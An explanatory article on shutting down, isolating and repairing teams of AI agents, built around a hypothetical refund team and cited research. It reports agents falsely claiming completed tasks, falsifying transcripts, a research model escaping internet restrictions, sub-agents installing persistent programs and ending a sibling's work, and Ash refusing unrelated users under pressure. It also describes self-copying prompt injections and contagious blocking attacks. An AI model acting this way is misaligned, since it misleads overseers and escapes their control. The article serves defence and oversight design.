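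Finally, the researcher told Ash and another agent, Flux, to act as relays, each responding to the other's messages with its thoughts and a follow-up question. The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the units of text that models process. During that time, the agents designed a protocol for coordinating agents, and Flux set up a scheduled job to check for new messages from Ash indefinitely.

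The conversation continued without either agent malfunctioning, because the instruction made every message a reason to write another and nobody had told the agents when the conversation was over. They used sixty thousand tokens over nine days, or about 6,700 a day. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, the total would have been 60 cents, which the owner of a busy system would probably not notice on the bill.

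People can also mistake an ordinary conversation for a loop. The researchers designed these tests after an earlier incident in which the agents kept replying to each other until their owner panicked and took Flux down. A user had actually been stepping in every few messages to make them continue. But attackers can create real loops on purpose. Shapira and colleagues cite earlier work in which prompt injection caused endless loops with a success rate above 80 per cent.

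### Automatic limits

An operator can set limits that end a conversation even if no one has noticed it. Software outside the model has to do the counting toward these limits, since a model in a loop may miscount.

A limit on turns would have ended the relay between Ash and Flux after, say, 50 messages. But if the limit applies to each conversation separately, Flux's scheduled job could start a new conversation and reset the count. A turn limit also doesn't prevent harm that takes few turns. In another of Shapira and colleagues' cases, a researcher overloaded an agent's email server with little more than ten messages, each with an attachment of about 10 megabytes.

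A spending limit stops expensive loops, but it would have taken a very long time to stop a conversation that cost a few cents a day. The retailer also needs a separate limit on the money refunded, because the refund team's payments agent may need only a few cents' worth of model use to issue a $500 refund. Both limits should cover the task as a whole, since ten agents that may each spend $20 can spend $200 together.

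A depth limit restricts how many times agents can pass a task on. It stops long chains but doesn't limit how many helpers each agent starts. If each agent may start three helpers and the limit is three levels, the coordinator's task can still produce 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 helpers. The platform has to record the depth in a field that travels with the task. If an agent leaves instructions in a shared folder and another agent picks them up, the platform may count the second agent's work as a new task at depth zero.

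A time limit is the only one of the four that could have ended Ash's background scripts, which used no model and exchanged no messages. For that to work, the platform must track every program that a task starts and end them all together. A time limit can't prevent harm done before it expires, and a hijacked payments agent can do great damage in three minutes. It can also interrupt legitimate work, since the coordinator may have to wait three days for a parcel.

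Email software has a simpler defence against this kind of loop. Under a 2004 standard, automatic replies include a header marking them as automatic, and other automatic responders should not answer them. Agents in a team have to answer each other, so the retailer cannot copy the rule exactly, but it could allow automatic replies only within an open task that has a stated end condition. Ash and Flux's conversation would then have needed an end condition before it began.

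### When has a group stopped?

After a stop, the manager needs to know whether the team has finished. Checking the agents one at a time can give the wrong answer. Suppose monitoring software checks the payments agent at 14:00:00 and finds it idle. At 14:00:01, the coordinator sends the payments agent a refund task and then goes idle. At 14:00:02, the software checks the coordinator and finds it idle too. The software has now found both agents idle, but the payments agent is working on the refund.

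Edsger Dijkstra and Carel Scholten solved this problem in *Termination Detection for Diffusing Computations* (1980). A group has stopped only when every member is idle and no message is in transit. Their method assumes that an idle member stays idle until a message reaches it.

1. The manager's software sends the coordinator a task. Every message in the group must eventually get an acknowledgement, a short receipt separate from any answer.
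2. When a message starts an agent working, the agent's delivery software notes the sender and holds back the acknowledgement. It acknowledges any further messages immediately.
3. Once the agent is idle and has received acknowledgements for everything it sent, the software releases the one it held back.
4. When the manager's software receives the coordinator's acknowledgement, the whole group has stopped.

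In the example, the payments agent's software would hold back its acknowledgement until the refund was complete. The coordinator's software would then hold back its own, so the manager would know that the team was still working. As long as any agent is active or any message is in transit, at least one acknowledgement on the path back to the manager is missing. If the network loses an acknowledgement, the manager never learns that the group has finished, but this is safer than a false report that it has.

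The method fails if agents send messages through channels that the software does not count. A note in a shared folder gets no acknowledgement, so the manager could receive the final acknowledgement before another agent reads the note and starts work.

Scheduled jobs also violate the method's assumption, because they start an idle agent without a message from anyone. OpenClaw, the software that runs Ash and Flux, has a "heartbeat" that starts each agent every 30 minutes by default to check whether anything needs attention, and it also has scheduled jobs that start an agent at a set time. If the reader agent and the coordinator are both idle at midnight, a scheduled job at 03:00 can start the reader agent, which posts a summary of a new email, and the coordinator begins assigning tasks again. A message queued since the afternoon can have the same effect.

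The retailer can handle this by counting each scheduled job as a message in transit until it runs or someone deletes it. By that standard, a team with a recurring heartbeat never stops, so the manager has to switch off the schedule as well as the agents.

The method detects that work has ended but cannot end it. To stop the whole refund team, the manager could take these steps in order:

1. Tell the payment service to refuse the team's requests.
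2. Freeze the queue and the scheduler, so that nothing can start an agent.
3. End the agents' processes and every program they started.
4. Check the payment service's log for late requests.

The order matters because the first step protects the money even if the others fail. That step would also be worth taking on its own if only the payments agent were behaving strangely.

### How long a revoked credential keeps working

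When the manager tells the payment service directly to refuse requests, the effect can be immediate. Revoking a token at the server that issued it may take longer. Many services check tokens offline, verifying the signature and expiry time without contacting the issuer, so they continue to accept a revoked token until it expires.

Suppose the payments agent makes 20 calls a minute with a token that lasts 15 minutes. If the manager revokes the token just after the server issues it, the agent can still make up to 20 × 15 = 300 calls before it expires. If each call refunds a different order at the $500 limit, the refunds total $150,000.

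The payment service could instead ask the issuer whether the token is still valid. OAuth has had a standard for such status checks since 2015. To reduce traffic, the service may cache each answer, storing and reusing it for a short time. If it keeps answers for five seconds and the calls come three seconds apart, at most two calls can get through after the token is revoked.

| How the payment service checks the token | Longest delay | Further calls | Greatest loss |
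|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | 15 minutes | 300 | $150,000 |
| Status check, with answers cached for 5 seconds | 5 seconds | 2 | $1,000 |
| Status check on every call | Almost none | 0, apart from calls already accepted | One refund for each such call |

These figures assume the agent keeps to its usual pace. A hijacked agent could send 100 calls a second, or 500 in the five seconds, so the payment service must also limit how fast it accepts calls. The issuer must also refuse to renew the token, or the delay has no upper bound.

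Delegation can add to the delay. Suppose the coordinator's 15-minute token lets it obtain new tokens from the supplier's server, which checks the token offline. In the last minute before the token expires, a hijacked coordinator could obtain another 15-minute token there, so its access would last almost 30 minutes after the revocation. The supplier's server can prevent this by never issuing a token that outlasts the one it came from. A macaroon with an expiry time has this limit by design.

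### Cutting off the model

An operator that runs its own models can also revoke an agent's access to the model. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes such a system for the company's research. Every job that uses a model, including training runs and tests with agents, gets an identifier. According to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, jobs that involve agents also need an approved safety case, a documented argument that the work is safe enough to proceed.

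Before a model produces output for a job, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. If someone has stopped the job, the software refuses the job's request for output. This works even if the job's own shutdown code is broken or its agents are uncooperative. OpenAI also designed the system to stop all model output if Control Room goes down.

A stop takes effect within 35 seconds. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI as saying that cached authorisations cause the delay. They also cause the five-second delay at the retailer's payment service. An agent making a call every three seconds could make at most 12 calls in 35 seconds. OpenAI says it is working to eliminate the delay.

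Control Room cuts off only the model. CIOL notes that the job's other processes may keep running, so a similar system would not have stopped Ash's two background scripts. OpenAI has published no independent tests of Control Room and no figures on how often it has stopped jobs or how many stops were false alarms.

Deciding to stop can take much longer than stopping. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Fortune, August 2026) describes new procedures at OpenAI under which monitoring software should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the run. If each stage took the full time allowed, an agent making 20 calls a minute could make about 1,200 calls before the order to stop, compared with 12 after it.

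The following month, according to NDTV, an OpenAI research model got around its internet restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. The monitoring software raised an alert and a human reviewer acknowledged it, but the run did not stop automatically as intended. OpenAI said this led to confusion about whether the run should have stopped. Someone stopped it manually about two and a half hours later, which is enough time for 3,000 calls at the same rate.

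The UK's AI Security Institute reacted faster during a cybersecurity test on 28 July. It ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of noticing unusual data transfers, according to Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*.

An automatic pause could remove most of this delay for the refund team. The payment service could stop paying refunds once they total more than $2,000 in an hour, then ask the manager whether to continue. On a busy day after a sale, some customers would wait longer for their money. That is a small drawback if the manager would otherwise take an hour to look at an alert.

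### Who may stop the team?

If a message can stop the agents, an attacker can send one to block their legitimate work. Security engineers call this denial of service. Suppose a customer emails that fraud investigators have ordered an immediate halt to all refunds. The reader agent summarises the email, the coordinator passes the order on, and the payments agent stops refunds for all customers.

This happened to Ash when a researcher demanded that it leave the Discord server. Ash had named six researchers in a public post without their consent, and one of them used this mistake to demand more and more concessions. Ash agreed to delete information from its memory and then to leave, and in the meantime it refused to answer other users who had nothing to do with the complaint. The researcher had no authority over Ash. After more than an hour, Ash's owner told Ash that the server was Ash's and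 that it should kick out anyone who wanted it gone, and Ash immediately agreed to stay.

A message in the refund team's channel should therefore never count as a stop order, even if it carries the manager's name. An agent that receives a message telling it to stop can alert the manager and may pause its current task, but only software outside the models should be able to stop the team. On the message board in the OpenAI incident, any agent could have posted HOLD under another agent's name.

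The manager needs a separate control page with its own login, and a deputy needs the same access when the manager is away. A stop order should name the agent, task or team it covers, and include a number that prevents anyone from reusing an old order. The payment service's automatic limits should be able to pause payments without waiting for a person. The coordinator should be able to cancel tasks it created, but not those of other agents. The supplier can withdraw its own agent at any time, but should not be able to stop the retailer's.

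It should usually take fewer people to stop a conversation than to restart it. When agents handle refunds, for example, a mistaken stop delays some payments, which is less harmful than a mistaken restart that lets a thief continue. In a hospital or a power network, however, a sudden halt can be dangerous, so the operator must first have another way to keep essential functions running.

Some software makes it hard to give someone permission only to stop agents. Agno's *Cancel Agent Task* describes a framework in which a caller with restricted permissions can cancel agents' tasks only with the permission to run agents, or a broader one. A deputy who should only be able to stop the payments agent would also receive permission to start it. Agno identifies the caller by their login, and a name written in the request cannot override it.

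If a system stops everything when its control service fails, an attacker can halt the work by overloading that service. For OpenAI's research, such a halt would waste computing time, which is easier to accept than agents running without control. The retailer could stop payments when its control service fails but let the reader agent keep opening mail.

*AI Kill Switch* (2026) argues that organisations should decide before an emergency who can shut a system down, when they should do it, and what happens next. Its example is Knight Capital, a trading firm that installed faulty software in August 2012 and lost more than $440 million in about 45 minutes.

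### Stand-down drills

Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a stand-down drill. An organisation tells its agents to stand down, then checks that they have stopped all activity and can no longer access any systems. It must run the drill while the agents are working as a team. The article argues that no organisation should give agents access to its systems until it has passed such a test, particularly in national security and critical infrastructure.

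The drill measures whether agents can still act, although the article describes them as obeying an order. The retailer should check this in the logs of the payment service, the queue and the platform, because the agents' own reports would be poor evidence. Shapira and colleagues found several cases in which an agent reported that it had completed a task when the system's state showed otherwise.

A useful drill for the refund team would use test orders and begin at a busy moment, with ten refunds in the queue, a helper agent at work, a scheduled job due in 20 minutes and a note waiting in the shared folder. The manager issues the stop and measures the time until the payment service receives its last request. Everyone then waits longer than the system's longest timer, which could be a 15-minute token or a 30-minute heartbeat, to see whether anything starts again.

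The retailer should repeat the drill under worse conditions. One agent could run a script that ignores every instruction to stop. Someone could take the control page offline, or hold the drill while the manager is on holiday. Each run also tests whether the logs show what ended each process. The investigators of the OpenAI incident could not determine this for many of its agents.

The definition of the drill doesn't specify how quickly the agents must stop. Eurasia Review's article, which concerns defence systems, suggests that people must be able to prevent, interrupt or contain unauthorised actions within the time the mission requires. In its invented example, a logistics system's main screen confirms a stop while a delegated agent keeps redirecting shipments through another service, until it is too late to cancel them safely. The article therefore also recommends that organisations prove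 that a stop withdraws authority from every delegated process, and confirm the result from independent records.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, recommends drills and ways to block, contain or terminate agents quickly. It also advises operators to find and restrict persistence mechanisms, such as code that restarts after a shutdown or reopens access later. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, operators should have shutdown policies for misbehaving agents, failed controls, and monitors that go down or are tampered with.

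The guidance is voluntary and is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though it may also apply to companies that use them. It defines a control incident as one in which agents take significant actions without being instructed to, and it counts prompt injection as an instruction. The false refund on order 4417 would fall outside this definition because it began with a customer's text. The retailer's drills should also cover such cases, since a stop has to work whether or not an attacker caused the problem.

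### The duty in the EU AI Act

European Union law will require some AI systems to have a way to stop them. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, these people must be able to intervene, or to halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. The organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

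The duty covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Some are uses listed in an annex, including certain systems for hiring, credit scoring, education, policing and critical infrastructure. The others are AI in products that already need safety checks under EU law, such as lifts and medical devices. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the start of the duty to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

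Article 14 does not mention teams of agents or specify how a stop should reach work that one agent has delegated to another. A stop button that ended the main agent and left running the agents it had delegated to would probably not bring the system to a halt in a safe state, but regulators and courts have not yet applied the rule to such a case.

The refund team would probably fall outside the duty, because paying refunds is not one of the listed uses. Its coordinator might be covered, because it also helps the manager plan shifts, and the list includes systems that allocate work based on employees' individual behaviour or personal traits. If the retailer let the coordinator assign shifts according to how fast each packer worked, the coordinator would probably need a stop function that meets Article 14's requirements.

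## How does an operator isolate one part and repair the damage?

Stopping the whole refund team leaves customers' emails unanswered, and ending the agents' processes may destroy memory that an investigator needs. An operator can instead use quarantine, which cuts off a participant, channel or store while the rest keep working. Quarantine is the better choice when the operator knows which part is compromised, can close every path out of it, and can manage without it for a while. If the supplier's agent starts posting strange reports, the retailer can shut it out and keep paying refunds based on the warehouse's evidence.

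Stopping every agent is safer when the operator can't tell how far the compromise has spread. It is also safer when every agent has read the same malicious document, or when the suspected agent is the coordinator, because the other agents can do little without it. After the stop, the manager can release agents one at a time as investigators clear them.

### How far a compromise can reach

The pattern of links between agents determines how quickly one compromised agent can influence the others. Suppose five agents have two-way links and, in the worst case, each passes on whatever it receives. The compromised agent is at one end if the agents form a chain, or at an outer point if they form a star. Its position makes no difference in a ring or a fully connected group.

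| Pattern | Links in total | Others reached after one step | Others reached after two steps | Links to cut to isolate the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Star | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Ring | 5 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Fully connected | 10 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A harmful instruction takes four steps to reach everyone in a chain. A longer path also makes the instruction less likely to arrive if agents sometimes ignore what they receive. If each link passes it on half the time, it reaches the far end of the chain with probability 1/16, another outer agent in the star with probability 1/4, and any agent in the fully connected group with probability at least 1/2.

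The refund team forms a star network if each agent links only to the coordinator. The retailer can then isolate the supplier's agent by cutting one link, but a hijacked coordinator can reach every other agent in one step. The shared folder would again connect every agent to every other.

Experiments generally show that the links between agents affect how well a system withstands attack. *NetSafe* (2024), by Yu, Wang and colleagues, reports that attacks spread more easily through highly connected networks, and that performance in a star network fell by 29.7 per cent. *AgentSafe* (2025) tests a defence on chains, rings, trees and fully connected groups of 4 to 10 agents. In a ring of nine, the attack score was 77.67 without the defence and 45.82 with it, and the gap between protected and unprotected groups widened as the groups grew. But Yang and colleagues warn that changing the architecture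 often changes shared storage, permissions and oversight as well as links, so comparing two designs may not isolate the effect of the links.

### How harmful instructions spread

Two papers from 2024 showed that an instruction can spread between agents like a computer virus. In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari wrote a malicious prompt that contained an instruction for each agent to copy it into its output, so that the next agent would read it and do the same. In *Agent Smith*, Gu, Zheng and colleagues placed an altered image in the memory of one agent in a simulated population of a million. The agents chatted in random pairs, and those that retrieved the image passed it on.

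In such a population, the number of infected agents can at most double each round, so reaching a million takes at least 20 rounds (2<sup>20</sup> is about 1.05 million). In the simulation, nearly all the agents were infected after 27 to 31 rounds. This shows how fast an infection can grow, but the agents used a 2023 model and had no defences, so an infection today may grow at a different rate.

An attack can also spread through a group and stop its agents from doing useful work. In the contagious blocking attack CORBA, by Zhenhong Zhou and colleagues, an infected agent passes the instruction to its neighbours and then keeps repeating it instead of working. The instruction can look harmless, so it is hard for a model to recognise as an attack. Yang and colleagues list CORBA as the only direct evidence for this kind of damage across a group.

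Persuasion spreads more slowly. *INFA-Guard* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes attackers, which an outsider controls from the start, from infected agents, which start out honest and then adopt the attackers' conclusions. In an undefended group of 20 agents, the share that behaved harmfully or answered wrongly rose from 15.1 per cent after one round of messages to 20.9 per cent after three. In a group of 50, it rose from 13.3 to 17.3 per cent.

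Dealing only with the attackers leaves the infected agents in place. When Zhou and colleagues did this, attack success after three rounds was 11 per cent higher for memory attacks and 30 per cent higher for attacks through tools than when they also treated the infected agents. Removing the supplier's agent would therefore not be enough if the coordinator had already accepted its claims.

### Agents that inherit a compromise

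An agent can also infect others by creating them. *When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) examined three open-source frameworks, OpenClaw, Hermes and Agent Zero. In OpenClaw, a new agent can receive a copy of its parent's conversation history and tool configuration, so one injected instruction can reach every descendant. In the earlier example, all 39 of the coordinator's helpers could start with the attacker's text.

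The researchers demonstrated this with a harmless rule. They told a main agent to read a certain file whenever a message contained the word "popcorn", then had it create an agent to tell jokes about history. The new agent also read the file when a user sent it a message containing "popcorn", although nobody had given it the rule.

If someone removes the attacker's text from the parent's memory after the child starts, the text remains in the child's copy. In a related test, the main agent checked that a file contained the word SAFE and recorded the result. Another agent then changed the file to read COMPROMISED, but the record still listed the file as safe.

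The agents' permissions made the problem worse. An agent that OpenClaw had created for an unrelated task made a disguised program executable, ran it, and set it to start whenever the user logged in. Another agent followed a request in a message and ended the work of a sibling (an agent with the same parent). A compromised helper could use the same power to switch off a monitor.

Cai and colleagues reproduced the core weaknesses on OpenClaw with models from five other vendors, which suggests that changing the model would not solve the problem. They reported demonstrations without success rates. Hermes and Agent Zero give new agents a narrower starting prompt, so less passes from a parent agent to its child, but the researchers attribute this mainly to the frameworks having fewer features.

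Established coding agents have similar weaknesses. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, compared agents with operating systems and ran thirteen experiments on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. They found that sub-agents inherit their parent's permissions. They also found that the software can report that a task has stopped while its program keeps running, because the task's identifier may refer only to a wrapper around that program.

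Cai and colleagues propose a registry that fixes each agent's permissions when its parent creates it. A parent cannot grant a permission it lacks, and an agent may shut down only the agents it created. The framework would copy only the parts of memory that the new agent's role requires. A shared log would record later corrections, and each agent would check it before relying on an inherited memory.

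The framework should run the check, since a hijacked agent could skip it. The log does not help if a child agent has already rewritten the harmful text as a new entry with no link to the old one. Because the registry never changes an agent's permissions after creation, an operator can restrict a suspected agent only by ending it or blocking it outside the registry.

### Detecting and cutting off suspects

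G-Safeguard (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) and INFA-Guard both look for suspect agents in a graph of the group's messages. Each agent is a point, and lines link the agents that exchange messages. A text model turns every message into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A neural network then scores each agent using its own messages and those of its neighbours. G-Safeguard looks for attackers and cuts their links.

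INFA-Guard also looks for infected agents, whose messages have changed under an attacker's influence. For each agent, it combines the embedding of the latest reply, that embedding's change since the previous round, and the average embedding over all rounds. It then produces two scores between 0 and 1, *P*<sub>atk</sub> for whether the agent is an attacker and *P*<sub>inf</sub> for whether it is infected.

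An infected agent must have received the harmful text from a neighbour. During training, INFA-Guard therefore penalises a high infection score for an agent whose neighbours all look honest:

penalty = *P*<sub>inf</sub> × (1 − *A*)² × (1 − *I*)²

Here *A* is the highest attacker score among the neighbours and *I* is their highest infection score. Suppose an agent has an infection score of 0.8. If both neighbour scores are 0.1, the penalty is 0.8 × 0.81 × 0.81 ≈ 0.52. If a neighbour's attacker score is 0.9 instead, the penalty falls to about 0.006. In use, INFA-Guard applies similar reasoning and may reclassify an isolated "infected" agent as honest or decide that a neighbour is guilty.

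It then replaces suspected attackers with copies of the agent that looks most honest, and uses a language model to remove harmful content from infected agents' replies. Zhou and colleagues measured the share of agents that behaved harmfully or answered wrongly after three rounds. The results for groups running GPT-4o-mini included the following.

| Attack | No defence | G-Safeguard | INFA-Guard |
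|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading prompts about common-sense questions | 59.3% | 31.7% | 23.3% |
| Malicious instructions through tools | 67.5% | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| Poisoned memory | 38.3% | 18.0% | 6.1% |

INFA-Guard was not always the best defence. With the model Qwen3-235B-A22B, AgentSafe cut the success rate of tool attacks to 0.3 per cent, compared with 3.7 per cent for INFA-Guard. INFA-Guard's overhead was modest, at 7.2 per cent more input tokens and 9.3 per cent more output tokens.

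These figures are not detection rates, and they may not reflect false alarms, because replacing one honest agent with a copy of another may not change the result. False alarms add up over several rounds. If a detector wrongly flags 2 per cent of honest agents in each round, a team of four honest agents has a 22 per cent chance of at least one false alarm in three rounds (1 − 0.98<sup>12</sup>).

Safin and colleagues report both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate for a simpler filter, the observer that removed false claims of approval before the validator read them. It caught the planted claim in 97.2 per cent of attacks, or about 175 of 180, and removed nothing from clean text. But the planted claims were blatant, and the filter does not remove the agent that sent them.

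The attacks on INFA-Guard came from existing test sets, so the results are weak evidence of how it would perform against attackers who adapt. An attacker who can see which messages lead to quarantine can keep rewording them until the embedding looks ordinary. Yang and colleagues' survey includes a 2026 paper by Zhang, Zheng and Chen titled *When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail*, and another on injections that evade detection by matching the subject matter.

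INFA-Guard would also fit the refund team poorly. It needs at least one round of messages before it can identify a threat, and by then the payments agent may have paid the refund. It replaces an agent with a copy of another, including that agent's role and tools. This works when several agents are answering the same question, but in the refund team it could replace the payments agent with a second reader agent. If harmful text arrived through a shared folder that the graph omits, the infected agent would seem to have no infected neighbour, so the software might classify it as uninfected.

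### Five questions for any defence

Yang and colleagues propose describing every defence by its path target, observation, intervention, trust boundary and recovery. The table does this for INFA-Guard and for the payment service's check for a signed approval.

| Question | INFA-Guard | Signed approval check |
|---|---|---|
| Which path to harm does it interrupt? | Harmful text spreading between agents | A false claim of approval leading to a payment |
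| What can it observe? | Agents' replies and messages | The refund request and the approval record |
| What can it change, and when? | Agents and their replies, after a round of messages | The payment, before money moves |
| What must the operator trust? | The detector, its training data and the message record | The payment service, the manager's key and the order data |
| What can it recover afterwards? | Later replies, but not every stored copy | Nothing |

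The approval check protects the money even if every agent is infected, and a detector can reduce the amount of bad work that reaches the check. With both defences in place, an infected reader agent could still leak customers' addresses without requesting a refund.

Research is weakest on the last row. Yang and colleagues find that recovery has been studied much less than spread, especially when memories, files, delegated permissions or created agents survive the original compromise. They stress that stopping the spread does not undo what has already happened.

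### Repairing the refund team

Suppose an attacker hijacks the supplier's agent while the payments agent can still refund up to $500 without a signed approval. The hijacked agent posts a returns report containing the line "damaged lamps need no approval". The manager notices the false refunds at 14:00 and finds the following records.

| Time | Event | Suspect? |
|---|---|---|
| 08:50 | The coordinator writes a task list | No |
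| 09:00 | The supplier's agent posts the returns report | Yes |
| 09:05 | The coordinator reads the report | Its later work is suspect |
| 09:10 | The coordinator saves a refund rule in shared memory | Yes |
| 09:20 | The reader agent, which has read only email, posts a summary | No |
| 10:00 | The coordinator creates a helper with a copy of its memory | Yes |
| 10:30 | The helper writes a list of refunds | Yes |
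| 11:00 | The payments agent reads the list and pays 12 refunds | Yes |

The retailer could repair the team in this order.

1. **Cut the links.** The payment service refuses the team's requests. The retailer shuts out the supplier's agent and isolates the coordinator, its helper and the payments agent. The reader agent keeps opening mail, but its summaries wait in a separate queue.
2. **Freeze the shared memory.** The retailer makes a copy for investigators, then blocks both writing and reading, because each further read could infect another agent. In the OpenAI incident, starting afresh erased the agents' messages.
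3. **Revoke descendant tokens.** The retailer withdraws the coordinator's tokens and every token derived from them. With macaroons, the payment service can refuse the original identifier, which all the narrowed copies share. With Token Exchange, the server needs a record of which token came from which. The retailer must also wait out any revocation delay.
4. **Find created agents.** The retailer looks for helpers, their own helpers, scheduled jobs and background programs. It checks the operating system's list of processes as well as the agent software's list of tasks, since a task marked as stopped may still be running.
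5. **Trace derived files.** Investigators go through the log in time order. Once an agent has read something suspect, they treat everything it writes or creates afterwards as suspect, and they do the same for every agent that reads that work.
6. **Restore a clean state.** The retailer restores the shared memory from before 09:00, then adds back later entries that investigators have cleared. It starts new agents from reviewed instructions. It can't undo a payment in the same way, so it checks the 12 refunds against the warehouse's records and tries to recover the false ones.
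7. **Readmit the agents.** Each agent gets new credentials and handles test orders before it touches real ones. The supplier's agent returns last, after the supplier has found out how the attacker got in, and the coordinator treats its reports only as data.

The tracing rule in step 5 will flag some work that the false line did not affect. A model may have ignored the line, and some of the 12 refunds may have been due. The rule is broad because investigators can clear a valid refund later, while one missed memory entry could compromise the restored team. The rule does not flag the 08:50 task list because the coordinator wrote it before reading the report.

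Restoring agents from their own saved sessions would be risky. Li and colleagues found that all three coding agents loaded a forged record in a saved transcript as a message from the user. If an attacker had altered the refund team's saved sessions, restoring them could therefore bring back the attacker's text under the manager's name.

Before readmitting the team, the retailer also has to remove the weakness that let the attack succeed, which was the payments agent's power to refund $500 without a signed approval. It can then confirm the recovery by checking that every refund since the restart has a valid approval.

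### Logs that agents cannot alter

The repair depends on the log line showing that the coordinator read the report at 09:05. If a hijacked coordinator could delete that line, investigators might treat its refund rule, its helper and the 12 refunds as unrelated to the supplier's report. Li and colleagues describe agents writing their own audit logs as a problem that ordinary operating systems don't have. In the OpenAI incident, agents falsified entries in some of their transcripts.

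The systems that agents use should therefore keep the records. The message gateway can log who received each message, the memory store can log reads and writes, and the platform can log which agent created which. None of this requires giving agents permission to change the logs. Investigators can still read an agent's own account, but they should not declare a file safe because of it.

A chain of hashes makes later changes visible. The log server computes

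*h*<sub>*i*</sub> = H(*h*<sub>*i*−1</sub>, entry<sub>*i*</sub>),

so each code depends on the new entry and on everything before it. Changing or deleting the 09:05 entry would change every later code. The server must regularly send its latest code to a separate system, because an attacker who controlled the server could otherwise recompute the whole chain. The hashes cannot reveal an event that nobody logged, or show that an entry was true when the server wrote it.

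Timestamps also need protection, because all three coding agents in Li and colleagues' tests accepted a time that a tool returned. If a false clock changed the report's timestamp to 11:30, the refund rule would appear to come before the report. The log server should number entries itself and timestamp them with its own clock.

Even a complete log does not show which event caused which. Yang and colleagues audited 44 evaluations. Twenty recorded full traces, but only one of those reported an explicit graph of how events depended on one another. Yang and colleagues recommend testing a suspected path by replaying it or removing one step. The retailer could run copies of the agents on test orders, with and without the supplier's report, and compare the refunds. The retailer should repeat each version several times because a model's output can vary.

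### How much power should the monitor have?

A central monitor can detect harm that develops across several agents, which a monitor beside one agent will miss. The supplier's report, the coordinator's refund rule and the 12 payments look more suspicious together than separately. However, a monitor beside one agent may track that agent's behaviour in more detail. Yang and colleagues also point out that a central monitor may rely on coarse logs, so it is not always the better choice.

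Central oversight also gives an attacker one valuable target. A compromised monitor could expose every customer's messages, ignore the attacker's agents and quarantine the honest ones. The attacker may not need to break into the monitor's server. Li and colleagues found that a model used to monitor permissions received text controlled by the agent it was monitoring, so a hijacked agent could influence its decisions.

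The retailer can keep most of the benefit by separating what the monitor can see from what it can do. The monitor could see the time, sender and recipient of every message, but request the text only when it raises an alert. It could pause an agent or cut a link, but not issue tokens, change logs or readmit anyone. Readmission would require two people, and the payment service would still check every approval. A hijacked monitor could then stop refunds for an afternoon or fail to report an attack, but it could not pay out money.
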